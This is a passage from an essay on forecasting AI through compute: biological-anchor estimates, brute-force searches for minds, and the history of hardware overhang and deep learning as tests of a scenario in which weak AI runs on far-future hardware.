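Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, based his estimate on the brain's signals instead. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons, and each passes on a signal between once every ten seconds and once a second. That makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce each signal's effect, it needs 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second to match the brain, with 10¹⁵ in the middle. The range is wide partly because nobody knows how much of a synapse's chemistry matters for thinking.

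An H100 chip already performs about 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second. A chip a trillion times faster would match a trillion brains on the middle estimate and ten billion on the highest, so speed would hardly limit anyone who had the right software. But these figures are for running a finished mind, and creating one may take far more computing.

### One lifetime

Children become capable adults by learning, so the simplest estimate of training compute is the amount of computation a brain does while a person grows up. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra 2020), a report for Open Philanthropy on the compute that transformative AI (TAI) would need, estimates this as 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a billion seconds (about 32 years), or 10²⁴ FLOP in total. Training GPT-3 took about a third of that, and GPT-6 Astra about a thousand times as much.

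Cotra considered 10²⁴ FLOP far too low for AI. GPT-3 had learned from roughly a hundred lifetimes of reading, and AlphaStar from 10,000 lifetimes of experience. Babies may also be born with useful expectations about faces, objects and language that a new model would have to learn. Cotra therefore raised the estimate a thousandfold. She then gave very low values less probability, because companies could already afford training runs that small and would have had a strong motive to try them. The resulting median was about 10²⁸ FLOP.

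Either budget would cover a lifetime of learning many times over. With 10³⁹ FLOP, developers could train a million billion different designs for 32 simulated years each. They would still need a design that learns as well as a child, and Cotra gave only a 5% chance that the computing in a human lifetime was the right guide to how much training would need.

### All the brains in evolution

Evolution found such a design without understanding anything, so its total compute is a natural estimate of how much a very crude search would need. Cotra dates the first neurons to about 600 million years ago, or roughly 10¹⁶ seconds. She assumes that for most of that time, about 10²¹ tiny animals were alive at once, each with a nervous system like a nematode worm's, performing about 10,000 FLOP per second. Together they would have performed about 10²⁵ FLOP per second, or about 10⁴¹ FLOP in total.

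Including large brains doesn't change this estimate much. Seven billion people at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second do about as much computing as all those worms, but people have been numerous only very recently.

Ahuja and Schmidt's *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* tried to check the figure by estimating how much computing the Sun's energy could have powered. It used the energy efficiency of the human body and brain to get upper bounds of 2 × 10⁴⁰ and 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP. These bounds must leave out nearly all the sunlight, since at the brain's efficiency all of it would have powered about 10⁴⁷ FLOP. The check therefore depends on how much of the energy reached nervous systems, which is hard to know for animals that died hundreds of millions of years ago.

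At Cotra's rate, 10³⁵ FLOP would cover about 300 years of evolution. A trillionfold gain from 2026, to 10³⁹ FLOP, would cover about three million years, only a hundredth of the history of brains.

However, human methods have already done much better than this comparison suggests. AlphaStar's whole training run used about as much computation as a hundredth of a second of evolution, yet it produced an expert StarCraft player. Cotra also points out that there was no evolutionary pressure to keep populations small, and that luck often decides which animals survive. A designer could breed fewer animals and test them more fairly.

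### Cotra's distribution

Most of Cotra's weight falls between these extremes, on estimates for training a neural network about as powerful as a brain. They use the formula

training FLOP = F × H × KP^α

F is the compute for each "subjective second", the time a model takes to process as much as a person does in one second. Cotra estimates this at about 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten times her estimate for the brain. P is the number of parameters, about 3 × 10¹⁴. KP^α is the number of training examples. K and α come from earlier experiments, and α is about 0.8.

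H is the most uncertain term. It measures how much experience developers need before they can tell whether a change has improved the model. A second or so is enough when the task is predicting the next word, but running a business might take years. Cotra's short range has a median of 32 seconds, and at that length her estimate of 10³¹ FLOP corresponds to about 3 × 10¹³ examples. Her medium range centres on about nine hours and her long range on about a year.

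Long examples may be necessary because evolution selected people partly for their ability to learn new skills over months or years. But Cotra also gives reasons to think shorter ones might be enough. An investor's work, for example, consists largely of separate decisions about companies, and skills learned over minutes may carry over to longer tasks.

Another estimate assumes that the model needs only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million. Evolution searched for compact genomes that build large brains, and perhaps researchers could do the same. Cotra doubted this, partly because a mouse's genome is about as long as a person's. If genome length determined the cost of training, somebody could have spent about $2 million to train a network the size of a mouse's brain to learn new video games quickly, but nobody had trained one.

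The table gives the median for each estimate, the weight Cotra put on it, and how many such training runs each budget would buy.

| Estimate | Median FLOP | Weight | Runs with 10³⁵ FLOP | Runs with 10³⁹ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One lifetime, adjusted | 10²⁸ | 5% | 10 million | 100 billion |
| Brain-like network, short tasks | 10³¹ | 20% | 10,000 | 100 million |
| Genome-sized model | 3 × 10³³ | 10% | about 30 | about 300,000 |
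| Brain-like network, medium tasks | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | about 3 | about 30,000 |
| Brain-like network, long tasks | 10³⁸ | 15% | 0.001 | 10 |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 0.000001 | 0.01 |

Cotra assigns the remaining 10% to the possibility that even as much compute as evolution used would not be enough. She could see a case for 25%, but not for 50%.

Kokotajlo puts the median of Cotra's combined distribution at roughly 10³⁵ FLOP, which gives the fairy's gift of computing about an even chance of being enough. With 10³⁹ FLOP, the chance rises to very roughly three quarters. Both figures assume 2020 methods with a few years of engineering. They also assume suitable data and training environments, which a faster computer doesn't guarantee.

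### Searching for a mind by brute force

If neural networks lack some essential ingredient however large they get, as a sceptic might say, Kokotajlo suggests using the compute to search for it. He calls one such search "Crystal Nights", after a short story in which people breed intelligent creatures inside a computer. Developers would build a planet-sized virtual world, fill it with simple creatures that have varied bodies and minds, and let them compete and reproduce.

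Cotra estimates that simulating evolution would take 10⁴¹ FLOP, so developers with 10³⁵ would have to be a million times more efficient than nature. Kokotajlo suggests starting with large-brained land animals, which might save one or two orders of magnitude. The designers could make big brains easier to feed, raise the mutation rate and prevent wasteful contests, such as competition to grow ever larger antlers. They could also place monoliths around the simulated world to give food to any creature that solves a puzzle. This would be like breeding dogs, which changes animals much faster than natural selection does.

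Simulating a smaller population could by itself cut the computation by a factor of a million. Suppose the world holds 10,000 animals, each with a hundredth of a human brain's processing rate, for 100 million simulated years. Their brains would use about 3 × 10³² FLOP, and the fairy's computing budget would be enough for about 300 such worlds. Nobody knows whether such a small population would ever evolve intelligence, since far fewer useful mutations would arise. With 10³⁹ FLOP, the developers could simulate populations ten thousand times larger and still run about 300 worlds.

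In Kokotajlo's "Neuromorph", developers would scan a real brain as well as they can, fill in the missing details at random in a biologically plausible way, and run the result for a simulated year to see whether it learns anything. Simulating one brain for a year takes about 10²⁵ FLOP with a detailed model of each neuron, so 10³⁵ FLOP would be enough for 100,000 rounds of 100,000 brains, with each round adjusting the wiring and the rules by which neurons change. Developers wouldn't have to copy a particular person's mind, which is much harder. But if the neuron model leaves out something essential, every brain will lack it, and even a trillion times more compute won't fix that. Developers would also need some way to recognise slight progress, because a brain that is almost right may behave no more sensibly than one that is completely wrong.

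The purest form of brute force is a theoretical agent called AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter described in 2000. AIXI considers every program that could be generating what it observes. It gives a program of n bits a weight of 2^−n, so simpler explanations count for more, and drops any program that has made a wrong prediction. It then takes the action with the highest expected reward under the remaining programs. No computer can run AIXI, because there are infinitely many programs and no general way to tell which will finish.

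Hutter's AIXItl is a version that a computer could run in principle. It considers only programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps to choose each action. The programs also estimate how much reward they will earn, and AIXItl accepts only those that come with a proof that they never overestimate it. At each step it follows the program with the highest estimate. Hutter proved that it does at least as well as any program within those limits that can supply such a proof, whatever the task. This is general intelligence in a very strong sense, but each action takes on the order of

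t × 2^l

steps, because the number of possible programs doubles with every extra bit.

A trillion is about 2⁴⁰, so a trillionfold gain lets AIXItl try programs just 40 bits longer, or five letters of ordinary text. Even if every program took a single step, 10³⁹ operations would cover only programs of up to about 16 letters. There are about 10³⁰¹ possible programs of 125 letters. Far-future hardware therefore makes no practical difference to AIXItl, although it makes simulated evolution almost feasible. Evolution needs far less computation because it builds on partial success. An animal that sees slightly better leaves more offspring, whereas AIXItl tries every program without using information from the ones that nearly work.

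### Two problems with the evolution estimate

Cotra's estimate of 10⁴¹ FLOP covers only brains. The forecaster Nuño Sempere objected that simulating the world animals evolved in, with its weather, food and predators, might take far more computation than simulating their brains. Ahuja and Schmidt originally set out to measure how much computation the environment would add, but found it hard to make progress. Cotra expects a training environment to take substantially less computation to run than the agent inside it.

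Which of them is right probably depends on the animal. A nematode's 10,000 FLOP per second is only enough to update a thousand patches of soil ten times a second, at one operation per update, so simulating a world detailed enough for worms could easily take more computing than simulating the worms. A games console draws a convincing landscape with about 10¹³ FLOP per second, a hundredth of what a human brain does on the middle estimate. The objection is therefore strong against repeating evolution from its beginning but much weaker against Kokotajlo's version, which starts with large-brained animals. It would be strong against that version too if intelligence depended on physical details that games leave out.

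We may also have been lucky. Intelligent life may arise on only one suitable planet in a billion, but anyone who wonders about it will live on a planet where it did. We therefore can't infer from our existence that evolution finds intelligence easily. If the chance of success is p, a simulation needs 1/p attempts on average. At one in a billion, the expected computation rises from 10⁴¹ to 10⁵⁰ FLOP, and a trillionfold gain would be far from enough.

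In 2012, Carl Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom addressed this problem by looking for evidence that our own existence does not guarantee, such as problem-solving in octopuses and crows. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses had very little brain, so octopuses evolved this ability separately, and we would exist even if they hadn't. Some steps towards intelligence therefore seem fairly easy once animals have neurons. Octopuses don't do mathematics, though, so the last steps could still be rare. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that such evidence overcomes the objection either completely or moderately, depending on unresolved questions about how to reason from one's own existence.

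Luck in evolution matters less if developers don't have to repeat evolution. People have already found neural networks that recognise objects, write programs and prove theorems, using a tiny fraction of evolution's compute.

### What biological figures can tell us

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky objects more broadly that the brain's use of a resource is little help in predicting when AI will arrive, because AI will use the resource differently. The brain runs on about 20 watts, for example, but nobody could have forecast AI by asking when computers could draw 20 watts. He also expected researchers to find new approaches that no steady rate of improvement could describe.

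This is a strong objection to forecasting a date. Karnofsky's *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* defends a more modest use of the figures, which is to set limits on when AI is likely to arrive. The argument about far-future hardware depends even less on the figures, because it doesn't matter whether AI requires 10²⁷ or 10³⁷ FLOP if the computer can supply 10³⁹. A new approach that needed less compute would only make the threshold easier to reach.

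An upper limit on computing is useful only if the methods can reach general intelligence at all. The AI theorist Vanessa Kosoy questioned whether they can in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay. She asked whether a chatbot like Eliza, a 1960s program that follows scripted rules, could compete with GPT-3 however much it was scaled up. Another commenter, Mark Xu, suggested that every method has a range in which more compute helps, followed by steeply diminishing returns, and that new methods mainly extend this range. Kosoy replied that modern methods might then reach the end of their range before a brain-sized network matched a brain.

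The year in which methods freeze also matters because some methods benefit more from extra computing power than others. A trillionfold increase would do almost nothing for Eliza, because people would still have to write every new rule, whereas extra computing power has so far kept improving large neural networks.

Cotra's figures may also depend less on the methods of 2020 than they appear to. Cotra estimated how much less efficient AI would be than the brain by comparing human inventions with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. In *Open Thread 422*, the blogger Scott Alexander passes on a reader's point, from David Schneider-Joseph, that these comparisons would have given much the same answer twenty years earlier or later. The 10³⁵ median is therefore best treated as a rough guess when it is used as a threshold specifically for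 2020 methods.

### How the 2020 estimates have fared

Cotra combined the compute estimates with trends in spending, chip prices and methods to forecast a date. The median was 2052, according to Epoch AI. Alexander revisited the forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He found that it no longer looked plausible, because most current forecasts ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s.

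He attributes the error mainly to the growth of effective compute, which combines the amount of compute with how efficiently developers use it. Cotra's assumptions implied that it would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Over six years, the first rate multiplies effective compute by about 2,200 and the second by about 1.5 million. Cotra's estimates of spending and chip prices were close, but she expected better methods to raise efficiency by about 30% a year, and they raised it by about 200%.

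Cotra said she spent the least time on this part of the model. Her main source was a study of image recognition, which found that over seven years, methods became 44 times more efficient at matching a 2012 result. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where people have already made the obvious improvements. When the forecaster John Crox put Epoch AI's growth figures into a later model of the same kind, the date moved to about 2030.

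The compute estimates held up better. Alexander thinks the short-task estimate is ruled out, because AI could already do most tasks that take people seconds and was approaching those that take a day. The estimate he finds most plausible, which assumes a brain-like network trained on tasks of hours to days, is close to Cotra's average, and using it alone barely changes the forecast. He is unsure whether this reflects a sound method or good luck. It is also too early to judge the estimates, because no one yet knows how much compute transformative AI will need.

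There is better evidence about the lower threshold that matters here, the point at which AI stops being narrow. If methods became three times more efficient each year, GPT-6 Astra's 10²⁷ FLOP would be equivalent to about 7 × 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 methods. With the fifteenfold gain that the Dwarkesh Podcast's study measured for pretraining, the equivalent would be only about 10²⁸. The fairy's budget is more than a hundred thousand times even the higher figure. So if compute can substitute for better methods, 2020 methods would have produced broad AI on the fairy's computers with a great deal of compute left over.

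That condition is the weak point. Much recent progress came from training models to reason through problems, which a larger copy of GPT-3 might never have learned to do from predicting text alone. The methods of 2026 don't need the conversion, because they have already produced AI that isn't narrow.

### If general intelligence needs little compute

Yudkowsky also thinks the brain is a poor guide because good software could need far less compute. In a conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, he guessed that a superintelligence could probably fit a mind equal to a person's onto a 286, a computer chip from 1982. He thought human programmers might eventually manage it on a home computer from 1995, after a hundred or perhaps a thousand years of work. The 286 guess is hard to believe because the chip can address only 16 megabytes of memory and is too slow to do even a few operations on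 every point of a live video image.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes made a more moderate claim in 2023. He gave a 75% chance that a gaming computer of that year could run an AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann at human speed, a few years after people learn how to build one. Byrnes uses the lower end of Carlsmith's count, at most 10¹⁴ signals a second, and assumes one FLOP for each. The computer's graphics card performs about 8 × 10¹³ FLOP per second, which is close to that upper limit.

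He expects the real requirement to be perhaps a hundred times lower, because a programmer who understood the brain's methods wouldn't have to copy its neurons. Similarly, a laptop does far less work when it multiplies two numbers directly than when it simulates every transistor in a pocket calculator that multiplies them.

Memory is the main difficulty. One critic replied that a graphics card would spend most of its time fetching the strengths of 10¹⁴ synapses, and that about a hundred cards would be needed. Byrnes thinks the brain stores much less information than its number of synapses suggests. He first estimated 10 gigabytes or less, but raised the limit to about 100 after a reader mentioned Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised some 9,000 books. The new limit exceeds the card's 24 gigabytes of memory. But even if the critic is right, a hundred cards would be a small purchase for a company.

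If Byrnes is right, a large hardware overhang already exists, and AI is limited by software. That makes the scenario easier to defend in one respect, because we would already have had computers far more powerful than general intelligence requires, running AI that falls short of it. And if the missing ingredient is an idea, a faster computer won't automatically supply it.

But a low requirement also makes the idea easier to find by experiment. Byrnes estimates that raising a newborn into a competent 20-year-old engineer takes only about twenty times as much compute as one year of the engineer's work. On a machine a trillion times faster than his gaming computer, a researcher could run a million different learning designs through a simulated twenty-year upbringing in about ten minutes, provided the simulation gave them a world worth learning from. Researchers with such machines could still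 miss the idea for a while, but only if an enormous number of quick experiments failed to reveal it.

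## When hardware ran ahead of AI

Weak AI has already coexisted with rapidly improving computers for several decades. In October 2010, Carl Shulman and the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg gave a talk in Munich on what this implied for the future of AI. *Why early singularities are softer* (Sandberg 2010), a blog summary of the talk, notes that since 1970 hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people working in computer science about twentyfold, but AI had not improved nearly as radically.

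A billionfold gain in forty years means a doubling every sixteen months, which is plausible for the amount of computing a given sum buys. *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2010) puts that growth at 100 to 1,000 times a decade, or between a hundred million and a trillion times over four decades.

It is harder to say how much AI should have improved as a result. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) estimated that chess programs had to examine ten million times as many lines of play to rise from beginner level in 1956 to world champion in 1997. If that progress in one game took a ten-millionfold increase, a billionfold increase spread over a whole field could easily look modest.

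### A software bottleneck

The talk responded to an older argument. According to *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010), several writers, including Moravec and Vinge, had argued that cheap computers would exceed the brain's processing power within a few decades. They thought the software would probably follow within another two decades, so human-level AI would probably arrive before 2060.

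Sandberg found the hardware forecast plausible. Critics usually objected to the next step, from better hardware to better AI, because people can have a powerful computer without knowing how to program it. Sandberg and Shulman therefore looked for evidence that better hardware had improved AI. They found some in chess, text processing and computer vision, and cheap computers had also drawn more people into the field. But in many areas the link was weak, and better software often brought larger improvements.

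Their explanation was that AI depends on rare inventions that people have to make one after another. Ten thousand people working for one year probably can't do what a thousand people could do in ten, because each experiment has to finish before anyone can use its results to design the next. Progress would then be slow, irregular and hard to predict, however many computers people had. Most AI researchers of the time also suspected that software was the bottleneck, according to Salamon (2011), who was writing for the Singularity Institute, where Shulman worked too.

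### Early and gradual, or late and sudden

Shulman and Sandberg's main conclusion was that, when the bottleneck ends, the effect of the first human-level AI depends on the size of the hardware overhang. Whoever builds the AI can use any overhang to run it faster, enlarge it or make more copies.

Suppose a human-level program needs all of today's largest computer, and the speed of the largest computer doubles every two years. If programmers already know how to write the program, they can run one copy now, two copies in two years and about a million in forty years. If they work out how to write it only after forty years, they can run about a million copies in the first week.

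We should expect the first case if hardware is the bottleneck. AI arrives as soon as some project can afford a large enough machine, which is near the limit of what researchers can pay for, and then spreads about as fast as computers improve. In the second case, software is the bottleneck. Hardware passes the level that human-level AI needs and keeps improving for decades while AI stays weak. Once researchers find the missing ideas, a great deal changes almost at once.

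Sandberg concluded that it is hard to argue coherently that AI will arrive both late and smoothly. If AI arrives long after the hardware is good enough, something else must have delayed it. Hardware will have kept improving during the delay, so the arrival will be sudden.

There are some ways around this. Computers might stop improving just above the level that AI needs, so that no surplus builds up. Or AI might need far more computing than most people assume, and arrive late because sufficient hardware did. Neither possibility helps a writer who wants weak AI on computers with power to spare. It would help such a writer more if AI needed twenty separate inventions, each making it somewhat better, because a large surplus of hardware would then produce a series of smaller jumps, perhaps spread over a century.

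Shulman and Sandberg's argument implies that weak AI on powerful computers is a coherent combination, and that pessimists about software should expect it. But it would be unstable, because a single successful program could end it within days.

### The computers that AI researchers used

Twelve years earlier, Moravec had explained the same disappointing record differently. Computers in general became about 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but the computers that ran AI programs stayed at roughly 1 MIPS (a million instructions per second). By his retina estimate, researchers working on robot vision had a thousandth of the computing power needed for one eye.

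The reason was that the money available for an AI machine fell as fast as computing got cheaper, as described in Moravec's *Power and Presence* (1998), a preview of a book chapter. The table combines prices from that preview with the machines named in his paper. Each machine provided about 1 MIPS, or a little less in the earlier years.

| Period | Typical computer for AI research | Price |
|---|---|---|
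| Mid-1960s | Supercomputer | $10 million |
| 1970s | PDP-10 | $1 million |
| Early 1980s | VAX minicomputer | $100,000 |
| Late 1980s | Sun-3 workstation | $10,000 |
| 1990 | Low-end personal computer | $1,000 |

These prices imply that 1 MIPS became 10,000 times cheaper. The growth Moravec gives for computers in general is ten times larger, but his figure starts in 1960, when an expensive machine ran at only a fraction of a MIPS, so the two are roughly consistent.

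American defence agencies funded AI generously after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957. Support fell as early programs disappointed, and fell sharply at the end of the Vietnam War. In the late 1970s, Stanford's AI laboratory got a 1.5 MIPS computer only because the manufacturer donated it.

Some researchers also thought they had all the computing they needed. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that his adviser John McCarthy, who organised the field's founding workshop in 1956, thought existing computers were sufficient for human-level AI and only theoretical breakthroughs were missing. Researchers who believe software is the bottleneck have little reason to ask for a bigger computer, so this belief can help keep bigger computers out of AI research even if it is wrong.

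After 1990 a researcher's computer could hardly get any cheaper, and each new one was faster. By Moravec's account, AI programs typically had 500 MIPS of computing power by 1998. Programs began to read print, take dictation and drive vehicles across the country. In 1996 one proved an algebra conjecture that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years, after running for five weeks on a 50 MIPS machine. The programs had improved too, so the timing alone doesn't show that faster computers caused these advances.

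Later figures for machine learning seem to contradict Moravec's account. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) found that the training compute of 19 milestone systems doubled about every 21 months between 1952 and 2010. At that rate, training compute grows about 120,000-fold in thirty years, almost exactly the gain Moravec gives for computers in general.

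The two findings can both be true, because training compute depends on the machine's speed and how long the program runs. The trend starts in 1952 at about 30,000 FLOP, which a 1 MIPS machine could finish in well under a second if each instruction did one calculation. Researchers could use far more compute on the same machine by running a program for hours or days, as LeCun's team did when it trained its digit reader for three days. A robot can't wait that long because it has to react before it hits a wall. Moravec's figure therefore describes the computers available to a roboticist quite well, but it understates the growth in compute behind the best learning programs.

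### Would a few supercomputers have helped?

In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), Robin Hanson asked whether AI progress depends on the typical researcher's computer or on the fastest one available to any researcher. If the typical computer matters, a funder could speed up AI by dismissing most researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest. If the fastest matters, a typical speed of 1 MIPS proves little, because some laboratories already had Connection Machines, with thousands of small processors working at once.

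Moravec replied that the Connection Machines had hardly helped. In 1992 he tried half a dozen ways of fitting a robot mapping program onto one with 4,096 processors. Communication between the processors was so slow that he never got more than about 40 MIPS out of it, while the ordinary computer on his desk provided 20.

Moravec was less confident about concentrating resources. If computing power doubles every year, giving 1% of AI laboratories the equipment of the other 99% would put them about seven years ahead. In his simple model, 1,000 researchers with ordinary computers reach human-level AI in year 20. Ten researchers with the same total budget could afford sufficient hardware by year 14, but he doubted that ten people could get through enough trial and error by then. He also conceded that if a few researchers suddenly received computing power of 100 trillion operations a second, other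 bottlenecks would appear.

That hypothetical gift is a smaller version of the Compute Fairy's, about 200,000 times the computing power that AI programs typically had in 1998. Even the best-known defender of the hardware view expected that researchers suddenly given that much computing power would still have years of work to do. His view is closer to Shulman and Sandberg's than it first appears, though he thought computing power set the pace under ordinary conditions.

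Hanson also questioned Moravec's examples. Progress had followed computer speed in chess, vision, speech and handwriting, but many researchers had avoided those fields because they seemed to depend on raw computing. They worked instead on problems where they thought programs failed for lack of knowledge, which a faster computer would not obviously supply. Moravec answered that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs enormous amounts of both computing power and knowledge.

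Hanson was right that the knowledge was missing. *A Golden Decade of Deep Learning* (Dean, 2022) describes Cyc, a project in which people entered millions of facts by hand, with little effect on computers' ability to learn for themselves. Language models later acquired much of this knowledge by training on text. Greater computing power did provide a way past the obstacle, but only after people had put a vast amount of writing online.

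Faster machines existed throughout this period, but their owners had other uses for them. Moravec mentions weapons design and codebreaking, and asks why anyone would use a $20 million computer to imitate one person when millions of real people are available. In 2004 Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and reached 10 trillion operations a second, the speed Moravec had estimated for the whole brain in the 1980s. Seegrid was then building self-driving warehouse vehicles that used about a billion operations a second, one ten-thousandth as many.

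### Old networks on graphics chips

Neural networks provide a better test of whether ideas or hardware held AI back, because their main ideas were decades old when the networks became successful. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) traces backpropagation, the standard method of training a network with several layers, to 1963. The method works backwards from the error in the output, calculating how each connection contributed so that training can adjust it. Other researchers reinvented the method twice, and a 1986 paper made it popular. By 1989 LeCun's team had combined it with convolutional networks, which look for the same small patterns in every part of an image.

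Hooker attributes most of the delay that followed to unsuitable hardware. Training a network involves many similar calculations that can run at once, but ordinary processors took instructions one at a time and fetched data through a single channel to memory. In the 1980s, governments and companies built machines that could do more in parallel, including the Connection Machine and those of Japan's Fifth Generation project, but designed them largely for programs that reason with logical rules. Makers of chips for neural networks had too few customers to pay for new designs.

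In 1990 Jeff Dean, then a student and later a leading engineer at Google, tried training a neural network on 64 processors at once, convinced that the method only needed more computing power. He now thinks it needed about a million times more, and that computers reached that level from about 2008. A millionfold gain in eighteen years means doubling every eleven months, faster than ordinary processors improved. Graphics chips may explain much of the difference, since a team in 2008 found that they could run some learning methods up to about 70 times faster.

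Seven months before Shulman and Sandberg's talk, Cireşan and colleagues published an experiment that came close to changing only the hardware. They used a graphics card to train large, plain networks by backpropagation, without the refinements researchers had added since the 1980s. Their best network had 12 million adjustable numbers, over a thousand times as many as LeCun's original digit reader. It misread 35 of 10,000 test digits, while the best earlier results, from more complicated methods, were 39 and 40 errors.

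The old method had at least caught up, though a margin of four digits doesn't show that it was better. Training took almost five days on the graphics card and would have taken about six months on an ordinary processor. The methods had changed a little, because the team kept showing the network slightly distorted versions of the images, partly using a technique from 2003. Without these distortions, such a large network would probably have memorised its examples. Cireşan and colleagues concluded that progress in hardware might matter more than progress in algorithms.

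Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* describes a famous result from 2012. A Toronto team led by Geoffrey Hinton entered a neural network called AlexNet in a contest based on ImageNet, a collection of 14 million labelled photographs organised by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. AlexNet's five best guesses included the correct label for 85% of the test photographs, ten percentage points more than the previous year's winner. Its design differed little from LeCun's networks of the 1990s, but it had 60 million adjustable numbers, compared with 60,000 in one of his networks from 1998. Two graphics chips made for video games trained it hundreds of times faster than an ordinary processor could have.

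### Ideas, data or compute

Faster hardware was necessary, since LeCun could not have trained a network of AlexNet's size on any chip of the early 1990s. But a faster computer would not have given him the labeled photographs used to train AlexNet. Li's team found images through Google's image search and calculated that students would need more than 18 years to label them. The team finished in two years by hiring people around the world through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks. Neither service existed when LeCun built his digit reader.

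Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms* makes a more general case for the importance of data. The AI advances it examines came an average of about 18 years after their main algorithm was proposed, but less than three years after their main dataset was released. For example, the program that learned in 2015 to play 29 Atari games as well as people used a variant of a 23-year-old method and a two-year-old collection of games.

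These averages can't separate data from hardware, because computers became much faster during the same 18 years. They also leave out datasets that never led to anything. Contestants in the first two ImageNet contests, in 2010 and 2011, already had the photographs, but the winners used a different method, support vector machines, and barely improved on earlier work. Data alone wasn't enough, and the experiment on digits suggests that where data was plentiful, hardware was the main thing missing.

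*Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2024) asks why neural networks took fifty years to succeed. The cost of the relevant computing fell by a factor of trillions over that time, but the paper considers computing and data only part of the explanation. Researchers also had to discover many practical techniques. AlexNet, for example, used a newer kind of artificial neuron, which the team's paper, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, credits with making training faster.

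One study that Leech and colleagues cite tried to measure how much was missing. Starting from the best practice of 2011, it used 1,032 bits, or about 130 characters of text, to describe everything else needed to train a network to 95% accuracy on ImageNet. The missing ideas could be stated briefly, but they may still have been hard to find.

Mistaken beliefs also held researchers back. Many thought that networks with several layers were too unstable to train, or were bound to memorise their examples because they had so many adjustable numbers. Marvin Minsky, one of the field's most influential figures, had helped prove that single-layer networks could not handle complex tasks, and many others avoided neural networks altogether for a long time.

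Slow computers helped these beliefs survive. Cireşan and colleagues asked whether deep networks really failed or just needed more training time, and found that almost nobody had checked, because checking took weeks or months. A six-month experiment is a serial bottleneck of the kind Shulman and Sandberg described, but a faster chip can cut it to five days. Some of the apparent shortage of ideas in 2010 was therefore due to a lack of suitable hardware.

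Invention also sped up after the hardware arrived. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* examined about a hundred image-recognition systems and found that better algorithms had the same effect as doubling compute every nine months. On this evidence, I think a lack of computing power was the main cause of the delay until about 2008, closely followed, for image recognition, by a lack of labelled photographs. Missing techniques and mistaken beliefs probably explain most of the few remaining years of delay.

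### How much one case can support

This history adds no support to the frozen-program reading, since nobody doubts that people can keep old software. It mostly counts against the frozen-methods reading, because researchers got far better AI when they gave methods from the 1980s much faster hardware and more data, with fairly small changes to the methods. A defender can still reply that the data included photographs, which no computer of 1990 could have supplied, however fast it was.

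The history gives the frozen-capability reading some support. Computing became trillions of times cheaper between the first neural networks and their success, and AI was still narrow at the end of that period. A writer in 1960 who imagined narrow AI on the computers of 2010 would have been right. But AI had improved by 2010. It had beaten the world chess champion, taken dictation and read cheques for banks. The record supports a long period of narrow AI much better than one without improvement.

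Even the support for narrow AI is weaker than a trillionfold gain suggests, because the computers of that period were not far ahead of what AI turned out to need. Virginia Tech's 2004 computer matched one estimate of the brain's speed, so it may have been fast enough to run a humanlike mind if anyone had known how to write one, but it would have needed about 950 years to train a large language model like GPT-3. Computers a trillion times faster than those of 2026 would be fast enough for both.

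The gap between the best hardware available and the hardware AI researchers used was also fairly small. In 1990 the best supercomputers did about a billion calculations a second, a thousand times as many as the computer running a typical AI program. By 2004 the ratio was around ten thousand. Those gaps are three to four orders of magnitude, while the scenario requires twelve.

Shrinking budgets could not extend the gap much further. They offset the gains in hardware only while the price of a researcher's computer was falling from $10 million to $1,000. After that, any researcher who bought an ordinary computer got a faster one, whether or not anyone wanted to support AI. If AI fell out of favour again and hobbyists with $1,000 computers replaced projects with billion-dollar ones, the change would offset only six of the twelve orders of magnitude. Offsetting all twelve would require computers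 that cost a tenth of a cent.

The gap also closed quickly once people put the hardware to use. Sevilla and colleagues found that training compute doubled about every six months after 2010, so it grew as much in twelve years as it would have in about 45 years at the earlier rate. Fluent general-purpose language models appeared about a decade after AlexNet. By then companies could make money from better AI, which few people could do in the 1970s, and today they spend close to a trillion dollars a year on it.

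This episode shows that researchers can go decades without getting much out of their computers, and can misjudge the reason at the time. We can't infer from one episode how long such gaps usually last, but lack of money and slow experiments would no longer be enough to explain a gap that lasted centuries on far-future hardware.

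## Hanson's forecast of brain emulations before capable AI

Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) is the most detailed published scenario with weak AI on far-future hardware. It describes an economy of brain emulations, or ems. Hanson expects that engineers will be able to make ems within roughly a century, and that ordinary AI, which people program or train rather than copy from a brain, will still be well short of human level then.

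Making an em takes fast computers, detailed scans and good models of how each kind of brain cell responds to signals, but not a theory of how the brain thinks. Similarly, a programmer who writes software that imitates an old video game console can run its games without understanding their code. So if progress in AI is limited by a lack of ideas rather than computing power, ems could arrive first.

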